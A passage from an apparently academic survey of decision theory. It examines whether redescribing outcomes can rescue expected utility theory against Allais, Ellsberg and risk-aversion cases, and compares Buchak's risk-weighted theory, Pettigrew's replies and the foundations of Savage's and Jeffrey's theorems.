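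The model violates the sure-thing principle for sums of money. When the prize on balls 12–100 falls from 100 million to nothing, the average prize for Q falls from 139 million to 50 million, so getting nothing on ball 11 hurts less. Changing the prize that both options share therefore changes how they compare on the other balls. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that theories of these feelings can either keep the principle or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

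A defender of redescription can reply that the figures above are expected utilities. They average the utilities of outcomes such as "nothing, when the average prize was 139 million", and the agent breaks no axiom when outcomes are described this way. Bell's paper on regret, *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), explores the possibility that expected utility theory seems to fail only because outcomes are described in terms of money alone. Baccelli and Mongin would answer that the principle again holds only because it doesn't apply. So their dilemma is a problem only for people who are troubled by the charge of triviality.

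### Feelings and bygones

In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) think that feelings belong in the agent's evaluation of an outcome, not in the outcome itself. They say it would be "utterly unpractical" to build a theory of regret on outcomes such as "0 with regret". That may be true when outcomes carry such labels, but it matters less when the theory uses a formula. The arithmetic of u(x) − d(average − x) is the same whether we read it as a special way of evaluating the prize x or as an ordinary utility for the prize together with the average.

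Mongin and Baccelli have a more direct argument against redescribing Allais's choices. Q1 and Q2 each contain an 11% chance of the lottery L, which pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent reaches L in a first draw and gets nothing in a second. She has missed 500 million at the same odds whether she chose Q1 or Q2, and the other prizes in the original gamble are now out of reach. Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why she should be disappointed in one case but not in the other, since "bygones are bygones". They conclude that we can distinguish getting nothing in Q1 from getting nothing in Q2 only by denying that a lottery over lotteries is equal to the single lottery with the same final probabilities. That equivalence is part of the theory that the redescription was meant to protect.

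This argument is good against someone who compares her result only with the prizes still in play, but less good against someone who minds having turned down a sure 100 million. She turned it down before either draw, and neither draw changes that. She may be wrong to mind, but the two-stage story doesn't prove that she is.

### Norms and new information on a menu

Redescription works better for Sen's examples. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how to fit norms such as politeness into the usual theory of choice. In their model, as Baccelli and Mongin explain it, a function identifies the options on each menu that the norm forbids, and the agent chooses from the rest. Baccelli and Mongin adapt the contraction property to this model. If every option permitted on one menu is also permitted on another, and the agent picks from the second menu an option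 that is permitted on the first, she should pick it from the first menu too.

The norm forbids the guest choosing cake from taking the largest slice. She may take the small or the medium slice when there are three, but only the small one when the large slice is removed. Choosing the medium slice from three and the small one from two doesn't break the adapted condition, because the norm forbids the medium slice on the shorter menu. Baccelli and Mongin object that the condition is again satisfied only trivially.

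The condition isn't trivial in general, though. Suppose we add a fourth, enormous slice and the guest takes the medium one. If we then remove the enormous slice, the norm still permits the medium one, so she has to take it again. If she switched to the small slice, she would violate the condition, and she couldn't use politeness as an excuse.

In 2001, Walter Bossert modelled the options of the visitor invited to tea as sets of outcomes. Before her host mentions cocaine, "tea" could mean tea in a house without cocaine or tea in a house with it. Afterwards it can only mean tea in a house with cocaine. If she ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as tea in a house without cocaine, staying away, tea in a house with cocaine, and taking cocaine, and if she would risk not knowing what sort of house it is, this one ranking explains why she first accepts and then stays away. Baccelli and Mongin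 approve of the model but note that the contraction property still holds only because the first menu is no longer part of the second. The ranking also implies that she should refuse tea if she already knows about the cocaine and her host offers her none.

Both models still need finer outcomes to handle the rigged offer. A norm against rewarding manipulators can't depend on the menu alone, since she faces the same menu, £20 or nothing, whether the offer comes from the die or the stranger. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to include the rigging in the description of the menu. Bossert's approach could represent an offer of unknown origin as the set "£20 from an honest offer or £20 from a rigged one", but this already distinguishes the two outcomes.

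### Redescribing the states in Ellsberg's case

In another version of Ellsberg's puzzle, an urn contains one red ball and two others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Ellsberg would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". These preferences violate the sure-thing principle because the two bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn.

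Baccelli and Mongin think redescription succeeds best here, because it starts with the states. Give the red ball the number 1 and the others the numbers 2 and 3. A state now specifies which number comes up and what colour each ball is, which separates the uncertainty about the draw from the uncertainty about the mix. If each number is equally likely, the chances of winning are:

| Bet | Both others black | One of each | Both others yellow |
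|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Several groups of economists developed theories of second-order expected utility in the 2000s. On these theories, the agent works out the bet's expected utility for each possible mix, applies a curved function to each result, and then averages them. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and the function is the square root. If all the ways of colouring the balls are equally likely, the middle column counts twice, because there are two ways to have one ball of each colour. Betting on red is then worth about 0.577 and betting on black 0.493, while "black or yellow" is worth 0.816 and "red or yellow" 0.803, which matches Ellsberg's preferences. Without the square roots, the two bets in each pair would be worth the same.

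The outcomes are still $100 and nothing, so this approach hardly supports redescribing outcomes. It changes the description of the states and the theory itself, which now applies expected utility separately to the draw and to the mix but not to the two together. Baccelli and Mongin regard this as a small and well-motivated departure.

Mongin and Baccelli also examine Richard Bradley's attempt to resolve the puzzle by redescribing its outcomes. Bradley adds to each prize the agent's chance of winning the bet, given the mix of balls. If both unknown balls are yellow and a yellow ball is drawn, someone who bet on red loses after having a 1/3 chance of winning, and someone who bet on black loses after having no chance. Their outcomes differ, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply. Mongin and Baccelli would instead add the chance of drawing the colour that came up, which is 2/3 for both bettors.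 The outcomes are then the same, so Ellsberg's preferences again violate the principle. Mongin and Baccelli prefer their version because it adds information about the particular result rather than the whole bet. But a bettor might well care more about her chance of winning than about the chance of yellow, so this reason alone can't settle which version describes her outcome.

### Is redescription unsystematic?

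Schwarz denies that redescription has to be ad hoc. If an outcome always includes everything that matters to the agent, we apply the same rule to every example, whether or not the example seems to violate an axiom. This also answers the charge of incompleteness. If an agent regrets missing 500 million, her outcomes on balls 1–10 include that regret, even if the person drawing the table left it out.

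He isn't interested in connecting this approach to theories of regret or politeness, because each allows people only a narrow range of goals. He suggests that someone who wanted to predict behaviour could keep the rule of maximising expected utility and restrict the utility function instead. He admits that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

This fairly answers the charge that redescription is unsystematic, but Baccelli and Mongin are still partly right. We can follow the clear instruction to "include everything that matters" and still be badly wrong about how much regret somebody feels or on which balls she feels it. Their calculations help catch such mistakes, even if we reject their conclusion.

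### Rules for some choices and not others

Filipović (2024) argues in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that we should stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity isn't a universal requirement of rationality. He imagines Herb, who wants only a high return on his shares. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat.

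Splitting "Fiat" in two makes Herb's preferences transitive, as splitting "home" did for Maurice. Filipović thinks this will nearly always work if the agent's own interests determine the splits, because whatever leads Herb to rank Fiat in two different places also gives us a reason to count it as two outcomes. If we overrule Herb, we need a separate theory of which concerns are legitimate, and Filipović doubts that it could be a short list of general rules. Suppose Maurice would feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home. It is hard to say whether that is a good enough reason to split "home" without already having a view about his preferences.

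Filipović therefore treats an outcome as something the agent can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. Staying at home is the same outcome whatever the alternative, so Maurice's preferences are cyclic, but Filipović allows that they may still be rational. Maurice can take the first acceptable option he finds, a method Herbert Simon called satisficing. Filipović also draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges decision rules by how accurate and efficient they are in a particular environment.

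He presents this as a sketch, and it has an obvious gap. He would allow cycles when people rank options by two or more distinct characteristics, as Maurice does with boredom and cowardice. This might rule out Herb, whose only aim is a good return. But Herb could say that he also cares about Italian companies competing with German ones. We would then have to decide whether that second concern counts, which is very close to the question Filipović hoped to avoid.

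Filipović's view accommodates an agent who dislikes manipulation better than one might expect. He allows an outcome to include its history, so $100 stolen is a different outcome from $100 received as a gift. Likewise, £20 from a rigged offer can differ from £20 from an honest one, and the agent can refuse the first and accept the second without breaking any rule. The manipulation may instead lie in the alternatives, as when a shop displays a bad kettle to make an expensive one look like a bargain. If the agent dislikes buying the expensive kettle only when the bad one is beside it, Filipović would presumably treat the purchase as the same outcome whether or not the bad kettle is there, and say that rationality may permit her to value it differently depending on the alternatives.

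### Keeping hope out of the outcome

Faria objects to redescription mainly when the agent cares about a feature of the whole option, such as its being free of risk, and when a richer model is available. Her main example is hope. Anna is on holiday and has left her car in a car park without checking the price. She can look now or later, and the charge will be the same either way. She may prefer to wait, because until she looks she can hope that the charge is reasonable.

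Rather than add "a few more hours of hope" to her outcome, Faria recommends David Kreps and Evan Porteus's 1978 model, which represents when the agent learns something. In a simple version, suppose that a reasonable price has utility 1 and a high price has utility 0, that each is equally likely, and that the value she attaches today to a prospect is the square root of its expected utility. If she looks now, she faces an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5. If she waits, she has a prospect with an expected utility of 0.5, which is worth about 0.71 today, so she waits. The drawback is that she no longer treats two prospects with the same final probabilities as equally good when they resolve at different times.

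One of Faria's reasons for preferring such a model is that differences in what people want should appear in their utilities. If one person values certainty and another doesn't, we shouldn't say that they have the same utility function but face different outcomes. This counts against rules that divide outcomes differently for each agent, but not against using the same finely divided outcomes for everyone, since someone indifferent to certainty can give "a million" and "a sure million" the same utility.

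Faria's argument about explanation and advice is more persuasive. If we add certainty to the outcomes of one gamble, we learn little about what the agent will or should do with the next. If we measure separately how much the agent values certainty, we can use that information in other decisions. Faria also worries that we change what hope is when we count it as another consequence to weigh. This seems weaker, because we also weigh hope when we give a number to late news in a model.

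In the rigged-offer example, m already measures the agent's dislike of going along with a manipulator, whether an adviser writes that dislike into the outcome or next to the money. Faria's objection to features of whole options doesn't apply here either, because the manipulation is present only in the states where the stranger rigged the offer. But if the agent also hates not knowing whether the offer was rigged, Faria would have more reason to keep that dislike out of the outcomes. The agent feels this doubt in every state, including those where the offer was honest, and the doubt exists only because the offer could have been honest or rigged.

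## Whether risk belongs to an outcome or to a whole gamble

A coin toss between £0 and £100 is risky because it could end in two very different ways, but neither £0 nor £100 is risky by itself. Lara Buchak thinks a reasonable person can care about a gamble's worst prize, its best prize, and how widely its prizes are spread. She calls these global properties, because they belong to the gamble as a whole. In her view, it is a mistake to treat them as part of the outcomes, and a rational agent who cares about them need not maximise expected utility.

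### Alice and Bob

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather guarantee himself $50 than risk having nothing. If outcomes are sums of money, expected utility theory has to explain both preferences the same way, by giving the first $50 more utility than the second.

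This seems wrong about Bob. Philosophers who think that utility only summarises an agent's preferences may not mind, since Alice and Bob have made the same choice. But the explanation also has consequences for other choices, as the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose that someone, however rich she is, would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If she maximises expected utility, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh with every $210 she gains. By the time she is $10,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1% of what it is worth to her now. Rabin showed that she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do.

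### Counting up from the worst prize

Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts with the utility of the worst prize, which she is sure to equal or beat. She then adds each step up to the next better prize, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁ to uₙ, the gamble is worth

u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(probability of uₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

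The function r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Richard Pettigrew explains in his post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) that if r(p) is less than p, the worst prize counts as much as before, but the chance of doing better counts for less.

For example, a gamble pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. If utility equals dollars and r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1 + (½)² × 1 + (¼)² × 2 = 1.375, compared with an expected utility of 2. (With this particular r, the agent values any gamble as if she had to play it twice and keep the worse result.)

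If Bob has this r, the toss for $100 is worth $25 to him, so he prefers the sure $50. He also turns down the even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. But he accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 if the possible gain is more than $3,000, so his caution about small bets no longer makes him absurdly cautious about large ones.

The formula also yields Allais's choices if the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million francs are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) is again p².

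P1: 1

Q1: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

P2: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

Q2: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent takes P1 and Q2, whereas an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take Q1 and Q2. They differ because of how the agent weighs the chance of winning nothing on ball 11. In the first choice, avoiding that chance raises the probability of a prize from 0.99 to 1, which raises r by 0.0199. In the second, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.11, which raises r by only 0.0021. The agent makes these choices whenever the utility of 500 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of 100 million, so the result doesn't depend on a precise choice of utilities.

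Economists had used formulas of this type since the 1980s. John Quiggin's 1982 version takes the probabilities as given, whereas Buchak uses the agent's own degrees of belief, which separates the agent's pessimism about what will happen from her caution. Buchak says that r measures how the agent goes about getting what she wants, in particular how far she will give up a good minimum for a chance of something better, and that it is neither a belief nor a desire for less risk. Two people who want money equally and agree about the odds can therefore disagree about a gamble without either being irrational. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts maximising expected utility as one rational way to choose, but denies that it is the only one.

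### Why not write the risk into the prize?

A defender of expected utility theory could describe Bob's outcome on losing the toss as "$0, having taken a risk" rather than just "$0". Buchak devotes a chapter of *Risk and Rationality* (2013) to this strategy, and she restates her objection as a dilemma in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

One option for the defender is to include the gamble in each of its outcomes and assign those outcomes any utilities. No other choice can then reveal these utilities. Suppose we want the toss to be worth 25. The utilities of "$0 from the toss" and "$100 from the toss" could be 0 and 50, or 100 and −50, or 25 and 25. In the last case, the toss is worth 25 whatever probability the agent gives to heads. The agent's choices therefore also stop revealing what she believes, which makes this worse than the general problem that any ranking fits some utilities. Buchak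 calls this proliferation.

On the other side, the defender can restrict the utilities. But Buchak argues that any restriction strong enough to prevent proliferation will sometimes make it impossible to assign utilities consistently. Her example splits outcomes by their rank within the gamble. An agent called Rhoda, with r(p) = p², has a 30% chance of a prize with utility 3, a 30% chance of one with utility 5 and a 40% chance of one with utility 6. Her formula gives

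3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14.

To turn this into an expected utility, we divide each prize's weight in Rhoda's formula by the prize's probability, then multiply the prize's utility by the result. The weight of the worst prize is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so its multiplier is 0.51/0.3 = 1.7. The multipliers for the middle and best prizes are 1.1 and 0.4. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their ordinary expected utility is 0.3 × 5.1 + 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 2.4, which is 4.14 again.

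Now suppose the middle prize is really two prizes that Rhoda wants equally, a coat with a 20% chance and a bicycle with a 10% chance. Since they tie, we can rank either one lower. If we rank the coat lower, its multiplier is 1.2 and its new utility is 6. If we rank the bicycle lower, the coat's multiplier is 1 and its new utility is 5. The coat gets two different utilities even though nothing about Rhoda or the gamble has changed. Buchak took this as a sign that no rule based on rank would work.

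### Pettigrew's way out

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. He had worked out the method in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*. He first groups a gamble's prizes of equal utility, then works out a multiplier for each group. The coat and the bicycle share the multiplier 1.1, so both have a new utility of 5.5, whichever we list first.

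A group with probability p, multiplier s and prizes of utility u contributes p × s × u to the value of the gamble. Buchak reads this as (p × s) × u, an ordinary utility with an adjusted weight. Pettigrew reads it as p × (s × u), an adjusted utility with an ordinary probability. On his reading, utility belongs to the pair of a prize and the option that produced it, and Rhoda maximises expected utility after all.

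His version also avoids proliferation. The utility of "a coat from this gamble" has to equal s times the utility of a coat received for certain, where r and the probabilities determine s. So once we know how much Rhoda values getting each prize for certain, and how she treats risk, we know the utility of every prize in every gamble. Pettigrew proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms has utilities of this kind.

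Buchak also objects that decision theory is about choosing means to ends. The prizes are the ends and the gambles are the means, so pairing a prize with a gamble mixes the two. Pettigrew replies that an agent who gets £50 always gets it as a result of doing something, and she may reasonably care what she did. In his example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone must either kill one prisoner or let a firing squad shoot twelve, including that one. If she hesitates, it may be because she thinks the prisoner's death would be worse at her hands than at the firing squad's.

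Buchak could answer that this is a special feature of moral cases. But Pettigrew sees the same structure in moral cases and gambles. To evaluate a death she causes, the agent starts with how bad it would be if she had no part in it, and adjusts for what she did. To evaluate £50 from a gamble, she starts with how good a sure £50 would be, and adjusts for the risk. These starting points serve as her ends, so he thinks she is still choosing means to ends.

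The comparison shows that an agent may care about the act behind an outcome, but it doesn't support Pettigrew's particular adjustment. Rhoda's worst prize has utility 3 if she gets it for certain and 5.1 if she gets it from the gamble. Pettigrew defends the higher utility by arguing that the gamble at least gave her a chance of something better. That may console some people, but others would be more annoyed to get the worst prize after hoping for a better one.

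### Utilities that change places

Buchak grants that Pettigrew has solved the problem of ties, but points out that his utilities rank Rhoda's best prize last, at 2.4. She thinks this might be tolerable, since the utility of a prize within a gamble need not reflect how much Rhoda would like the prize if she were certain to get it. Her more serious objection is that the order depends on where we put zero.

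That choice is arbitrary, so subtracting 3 or 5 from all of Rhoda's original utilities shouldn't matter, and it doesn't change any of her preferences between gambles. But after we apply Pettigrew's multipliers, we get:

| Original utilities | Worst prize | Coat or bicycle | Best prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best prize comes last in the first row, second in the next and first in the bottom row. If there is a fact about which of these finer outcomes Rhoda prefers, Pettigrew's utilities can't reflect it. Buchak concludes that these utilities are a "muddle" of how much Rhoda wants things and how she deals with risk.

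This is a strong objection to multiplying, but we can also redescribe the outcomes by subtracting. A gamble's risk penalty is its expected utility minus its value in Buchak's formula, and we subtract this penalty from the utility of every outcome. Rhoda's gamble has an expected utility of 4.8 and a value of 4.14, so the penalty is 0.66 and the outcomes now have utilities of 2.34, 4.34 and 5.34. Their probability-weighted average is 4.14, which matches the value in Buchak's formula. Moving the zero of the utility scale doesn't affect the penalty, so the prizes stay in order, and the penalty can't proliferate because r, the probabilities and the original utilities determine it.

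In Allais's problem, with the same numbers as before, Q's expected utility is 0.09 higher than P's in both choices. The penalty is 0.0999 higher for Q1 than for P1, which outweighs that advantage, so P1 is preferred. In the second choice, the penalty is only 0.0821 higher for Q2 than for P2, so Q2 is still preferred.

So we can include risk in outcomes without changing their order. Buchak's complaint about mixing two attitudes still applies, because we can calculate the penalty only from r and the whole gamble. Reading the penalties as feelings would also be unwise. Q2 has a larger penalty than Q1, so "nothing from Q2" is worse than "nothing from Q1", whereas on the usual account of regret, "nothing from Q1" is worse.

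### Estimates and plans

Pettigrew also argues that an option's value should be an estimate of the utility it will produce, and that Rhoda's estimates are needlessly bad. Suppose that a bet on heads pays 100 units of utility if a coin lands heads, a bet on tails pays 100 if it lands tails, and not betting pays 50. Eulalie, who maximises expected utility, values each bet at 50, while Rhoda values each at 25. Both value not betting at 50, which is exactly right. If we measure each error by its square, Eulalie's errors add up to 50² + 50² = 5,000 however the coin lands, and Rhoda's to 75² + 25² = 6,250.

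Buchak replies that Rhoda needn't choose an option that is sure to turn out worse than another. Her estimates taken together are worse than Eulalie's in every case, but only because squaring penalises large errors so heavily. Rhoda's 25 is closer than Eulalie's 50 to the value of whichever bet loses, and if we add up the errors without squaring them, the two tie at 100. There are good reasons to square errors when one wants an estimate, but Buchak regards a gamble's value as a measure of how well it serves the agent's aims, and it isn't obvious that this has to be an estimate.

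The philosopher R. A. Briggs raises a more practical problem, that parts of a plan have no stable value for Rhoda. By itself, the lottery L from Allais's problem, with its 10/11 chance of 500 million, is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to her, so she prefers it to a sure 100 million, which is worth 1. But when a plan gives her an 11% chance of getting one of these and an 89% chance of 100 million anyway, she prefers the plan with the sure 100 million to the plan with L. Rhoda therefore can't value L once and use the result in every plan that contains it, as Eulalie could.

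Rhoda may also change her mind partway through a two-stage draw. She plans to take the sure 100 million, but wants L once she learns that the other 89% has been ruled out. Buchak had claimed that Rhoda can still be rational over time, either by sticking to her plan or by predicting her later choices and planning around them. Briggs denies that the second method makes her rational. Buchak maintains that it does, and that Rhoda has natural ways to simplify her decisions, though Buchak counts the extra difficulty as a real drawback of the theory.

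### Do the theories disagree about any choice?

If Pettigrew requires utilities to have the form he describes, his theory and Buchak's permit the same preferences between gambles. Under both theories, Bob takes the $50, and anything we learn about his r from one gamble helps to predict his choice in the next. Schwarz cites Pettigrew's result as an example of the restricted utility functions he would use to predict behaviour.

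Buchak thinks Bob wants money and pursues it cautiously, while Pettigrew thinks he wants money from some sources more than money from others. Buchak's description seems more natural for Bob, who never said that risk was bad in itself. Pettigrew's is better for someone who finds gambling sordid and would think less of her winnings because of it. But we can't tell which description is right from a choice between two gambles.

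The unrestricted view permits choices that both of them forbid. Someone might hate uncertainty so much that she would rather have £10 for certain than a gamble that pays either £11 or £12. By Buchak's formula, a gamble is never worth less than its worst prize, so she is making a mistake if she prefers more money to less. The unrestricted view permits her choice because it lets outcomes include any dislike of uncertainty.

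In Buchak's theory, a gamble also can't be worth more than its best prize. So the theory can't explain why Machina's mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child if the outcomes record only who gets it. Anyone who wants to call the mother rational has to include fairness in the outcomes, whether or not they use a risk function.

### Where does a gamble end?

Applying Buchak's theory also requires deciding what counts as the whole gamble. Someone who wins 100 million francs still faces an uncertain future. Suppose that, whatever the agent chooses and whichever ball is drawn, later luck is equally likely to add or subtract 0.2 units of utility. P1 then leads to a utility of 0.8 or 1.2, and with r(p) = p² it is worth 0.8 + 0.5² × 0.4 = 0.9. Q1 has six possible results and is worth about 0.91, so she prefers it to P1. She still prefers Q2 to P2, so her preferences no longer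 show the Allais pattern.

Adding the same luck to both options wouldn't have affected an expected utility maximiser's choice. It affects Rhoda's because P1 attracted her as a certainty, and it is no longer certain. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have raised this kind of problem. Buchak defended her treatment of Allais's choices against them in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), and they answered in *No escape from Allais* (2020). A defender of Buchak can limit the gamble to the draw from the urn, but she then needs a reason to leave out the rest of the agent's life. Advocates of finer outcomes must instead explain which circumstances to include.

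### Is manipulation like risk?

Manipulation in the rigged offer is much more like a property of an outcome than risk is, because risk exists only because something else might have happened. If the stranger rigged the split, accepting the £20 means going along with his scheme, even if there had been no chance that the offer was honest.

A risk function can't replace the dislike of manipulation, either. When the agent knows that the stranger rigged the offer, accepting gives her £20 for certain, and r has no effect on certain outcomes. If outcomes record only money, Buchak's formula requires her to take the £20, just as expected utility theory does. To explain the agent's refusal, Buchak would also have to distinguish "£20 from a manipulative offer" from "£20 from an honest offer".

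*Localism in decision theory*, a post on Schwarz's blog, defines localism as the view that an outcome may not include the act that led to it, the state of the world or the alternatives. A strict localist would have to leave out the rigging as well, since whether the stranger rigged the offer is part of the state of the world. But someone can keep risk out of outcomes without being that strict.

An agent may also have both attitudes. Suppose she loses 50 units of utility by going along with a manipulator, and assigns probability p to the offer being rigged. Accepting is then worth 20 − 50 = −30 if the offer is rigged and 20 if it isn't. If r squares probabilities, accepting is worth −30 + 50(1 − p)² overall, so she accepts only if p is below about 22.5%. An expected utility maximiser who disliked manipulation equally would accept if p were below 40%. The difference comes from r, which represents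 her caution about the risk of manipulation, since her dislike of manipulation itself is already counted in the utilities of the outcomes.

Some manipulation lies in a whole series of choices. A salesman might make a series of offers, each fair on its own, in an order designed to leave the customer with an expensive contract that she would have refused at the start. No single offer need be manipulative, so a label on each price wouldn't capture what she minds. But the offers are spread over time, whereas the risk of a gamble is spread over different ways things could turn out. A full description of what actually happened to her would include the salesman's whole plan, so an outcome can record the manipulation if it consists of her history and not just the contract she ends up with.

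## Whether the proofs of expected utility theory survive

The classic theorems behind expected utility theory assume that any outcome could result from any option. That assumption is false once outcomes record how they came about. For example, an outcome whose history includes the salesman's plan can result only from options that a scheming salesman offered.

Redescribing outcomes more finely can remove prospects that the proofs of expected utility theory rely on. This matters less if we only want to describe an agent as maximising expected utility. We then need only some utilities that fit her preferences over the finely described outcomes, and redescription makes these easy to find. But defenders of the theory usually want to show that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, and for that they need a proof from the axioms.

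### A prize no lottery can award

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the agent has preferences over every lottery between outcomes. The four fine outcomes for Machina's mother had utilities of 0 (she picks Abbie), 1 (she picks Ben), 2 (Abbie wins a fair toss) and 3 (Ben wins a fair toss). To check the 3, we would offer her a lottery between "Ben wins a fair toss" and "she picks Abbie", and ask what chance of the first would make the lottery as good as picking Ben. The answer should be one third. But in one outcome of this lottery, Abbie gets the treat without a lottery, which is a contradiction. We also can't offer the mother "Ben wins a fair toss" for certain, because a toss that Ben is certain to win isn't fair.

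This leaves her with three options: pick Abbie, pick Ben or toss the coin. The two results of the toss could have utilities of 2 and 3, but −90 and 100 would fit her preferences just as well, because they also average more than 1. For any other strict ranking of the three options, some utilities would fit too. Independence therefore rules out none of the six strict rankings, and the theory now requires only that she rank the options.

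Other circumstances don't cause this difficulty. "£20 from a manipulative offer" can be a prize. A lottery can give the agent a 30% chance of it and £20 from an honest offer otherwise, or it can give her the manipulative offer for certain. She can have preferences over all the lotteries the theorem needs, so the theorem applies to a dislike of manipulation just as it does to a dislike of spinach. The difficulty arises when the circumstance is a fact about the lottery itself, such as whether there was one or how risky it was. Pettigrew's reformulation avoids this difficulty by starting from Buchak's axioms for gambles over ordinary prizes. But those axioms don't include independence, so his proof can't show that a rational agent must satisfy it.

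### Every outcome in every state

The problem arises sooner for Savage's theorem, and manipulation alone is enough to cause it. Savage's agent has preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. He uses these acts to compare the outcomes themselves.

The rigged offer shows why he needs them. Accepting is worth 20 − pm, where p is the probability that the stranger rigged the offer and m is how much the agent minds going along with him. If she is indifferent, pm must be 20, but p could be 0.4 with m at 50, or 0.8 with m at 25. An option that gave her "£20 from a manipulative offer" whatever the stranger had done would be worth 20 − m, so we could use it to find m without knowing p. But there is no such option, because if the stranger was honest, nothing she does can get her £20 from a manipulative offer. (We might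 try to learn p from side bets on whether he rigged it. That works only if an extra pound is worth as much to her in both states, and Savage uses constant acts to state assumptions of this kind.)

Some of the labels for Allais's choices create a worse problem. An option that yielded "0, having incurred an avoidable risk" on every ball would carry no risk, so the label would be false. "Nothing, after passing up a sure 100" can occur on every ball, if someone turns down a sure 100 million francs for an option that never pays anything. But it can't result from an option on a menu without a sure 100. Savage also needs preferences about an option that yields this outcome on ball 11 and "nothing, with no sure gain on offer" on the other 99 balls. No option could do that, because the menu doesn't depend on which ball is drawn.

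Broome calls this demand the rectangular field assumption. With two states, heads and tails, the assignments form a grid with a row for each outcome on heads and a column for each outcome on tails. The assumption is that the agent has preferences over every cell. The mother's four fine outcomes give a grid of 16 cells, of which only four are possible: she picks Abbie either way, she picks Ben either way, or she holds a fair toss in one of its two versions. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Broome himself noticed the tension between fine outcomes and this assumption.

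A defender of redescription can say that the mother has no preferences about the 12 impossible cells. Her preferences are then incomplete. That may not be a fault, but Savage's proof assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to her. Any strict ranking of the four possible cells fits some utilities and some probability of heads, so again the theory requires only that she rank them.

Alternatively, he can say that she does have preferences about impossible prospects. On the utilities above, the best cell in the grid, worth 3, is the one where Ben wins a fair toss however the coin lands. The mother might reasonably reply that she has no idea what this would be. Her position is worse than that of Maurice, who could never choose between his two ways of staying at home but can at least imagine each of them happening.

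### Ranking propositions instead

Richard Jeffrey's theory does not use the grid. Its agent ranks propositions, and acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, such as "I toss the coin", "it lands heads" and "Ben gets the treat". The ranking excludes contradictions, so it leaves out the impossible cells.

The theory's main formula says how good it would be for one of two things to be true. If A and B can't both be true, then

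Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

where P is the agent's probability and Des, short for desirability, is Jeffrey's word for utility. "There is a fair toss" means that Abbie wins one or Ben does, so the formula again makes the toss worth 2.5, and the mother doesn't need a view about a toss that Ben is bound to win.

Ethan Bolker's 1966 representation theorem uses two axioms, besides the usual requirement that the ranking be complete, transitive and continuous. According to Averaging, if A and B are incompatible, "A or B" is never better than the better of them or worse than the worse. Impartiality connects preference with belief. Suppose that A and B are equally good, with a desirability of 10, and C has a desirability of 0 and a probability of 0.2. If A has a probability of 0.3, "A or C" is worth 3/0.5 = 6. If B has a probability of only 0.1, "B or C" is worth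 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The two disjunctions are equally good only if A and B are equally likely, so we can test for equal probability by comparing the disjunctions. Impartiality requires that this test give the same answer whichever C we use, as long as C isn't as good as A and B and is incompatible with both.

Bolker proved that, given some conditions on the set of propositions, an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if some probabilities and desirabilities obeying Jeffrey's formula represent her ranking. So if the axioms are requirements of rationality, a rational agent provably maximises something. But the axioms don't include independence or the sure-thing principle, and what she maximises need not be an expected utility in Savage's sense.

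Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, identify two principles that would restore von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, an agent who knows the objective chance of an event believes in it to exactly that degree. Under Chance Neutrality, once she knows whether the event happened, she doesn't care how likely it was.

Take a lottery with a 0.2 chance of £1,000 and nothing otherwise. On Jeffrey's theory its value is

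P(win given the lottery) × Des(£1,000 from the lottery) + P(lose given the lottery) × Des(£0 from the lottery).

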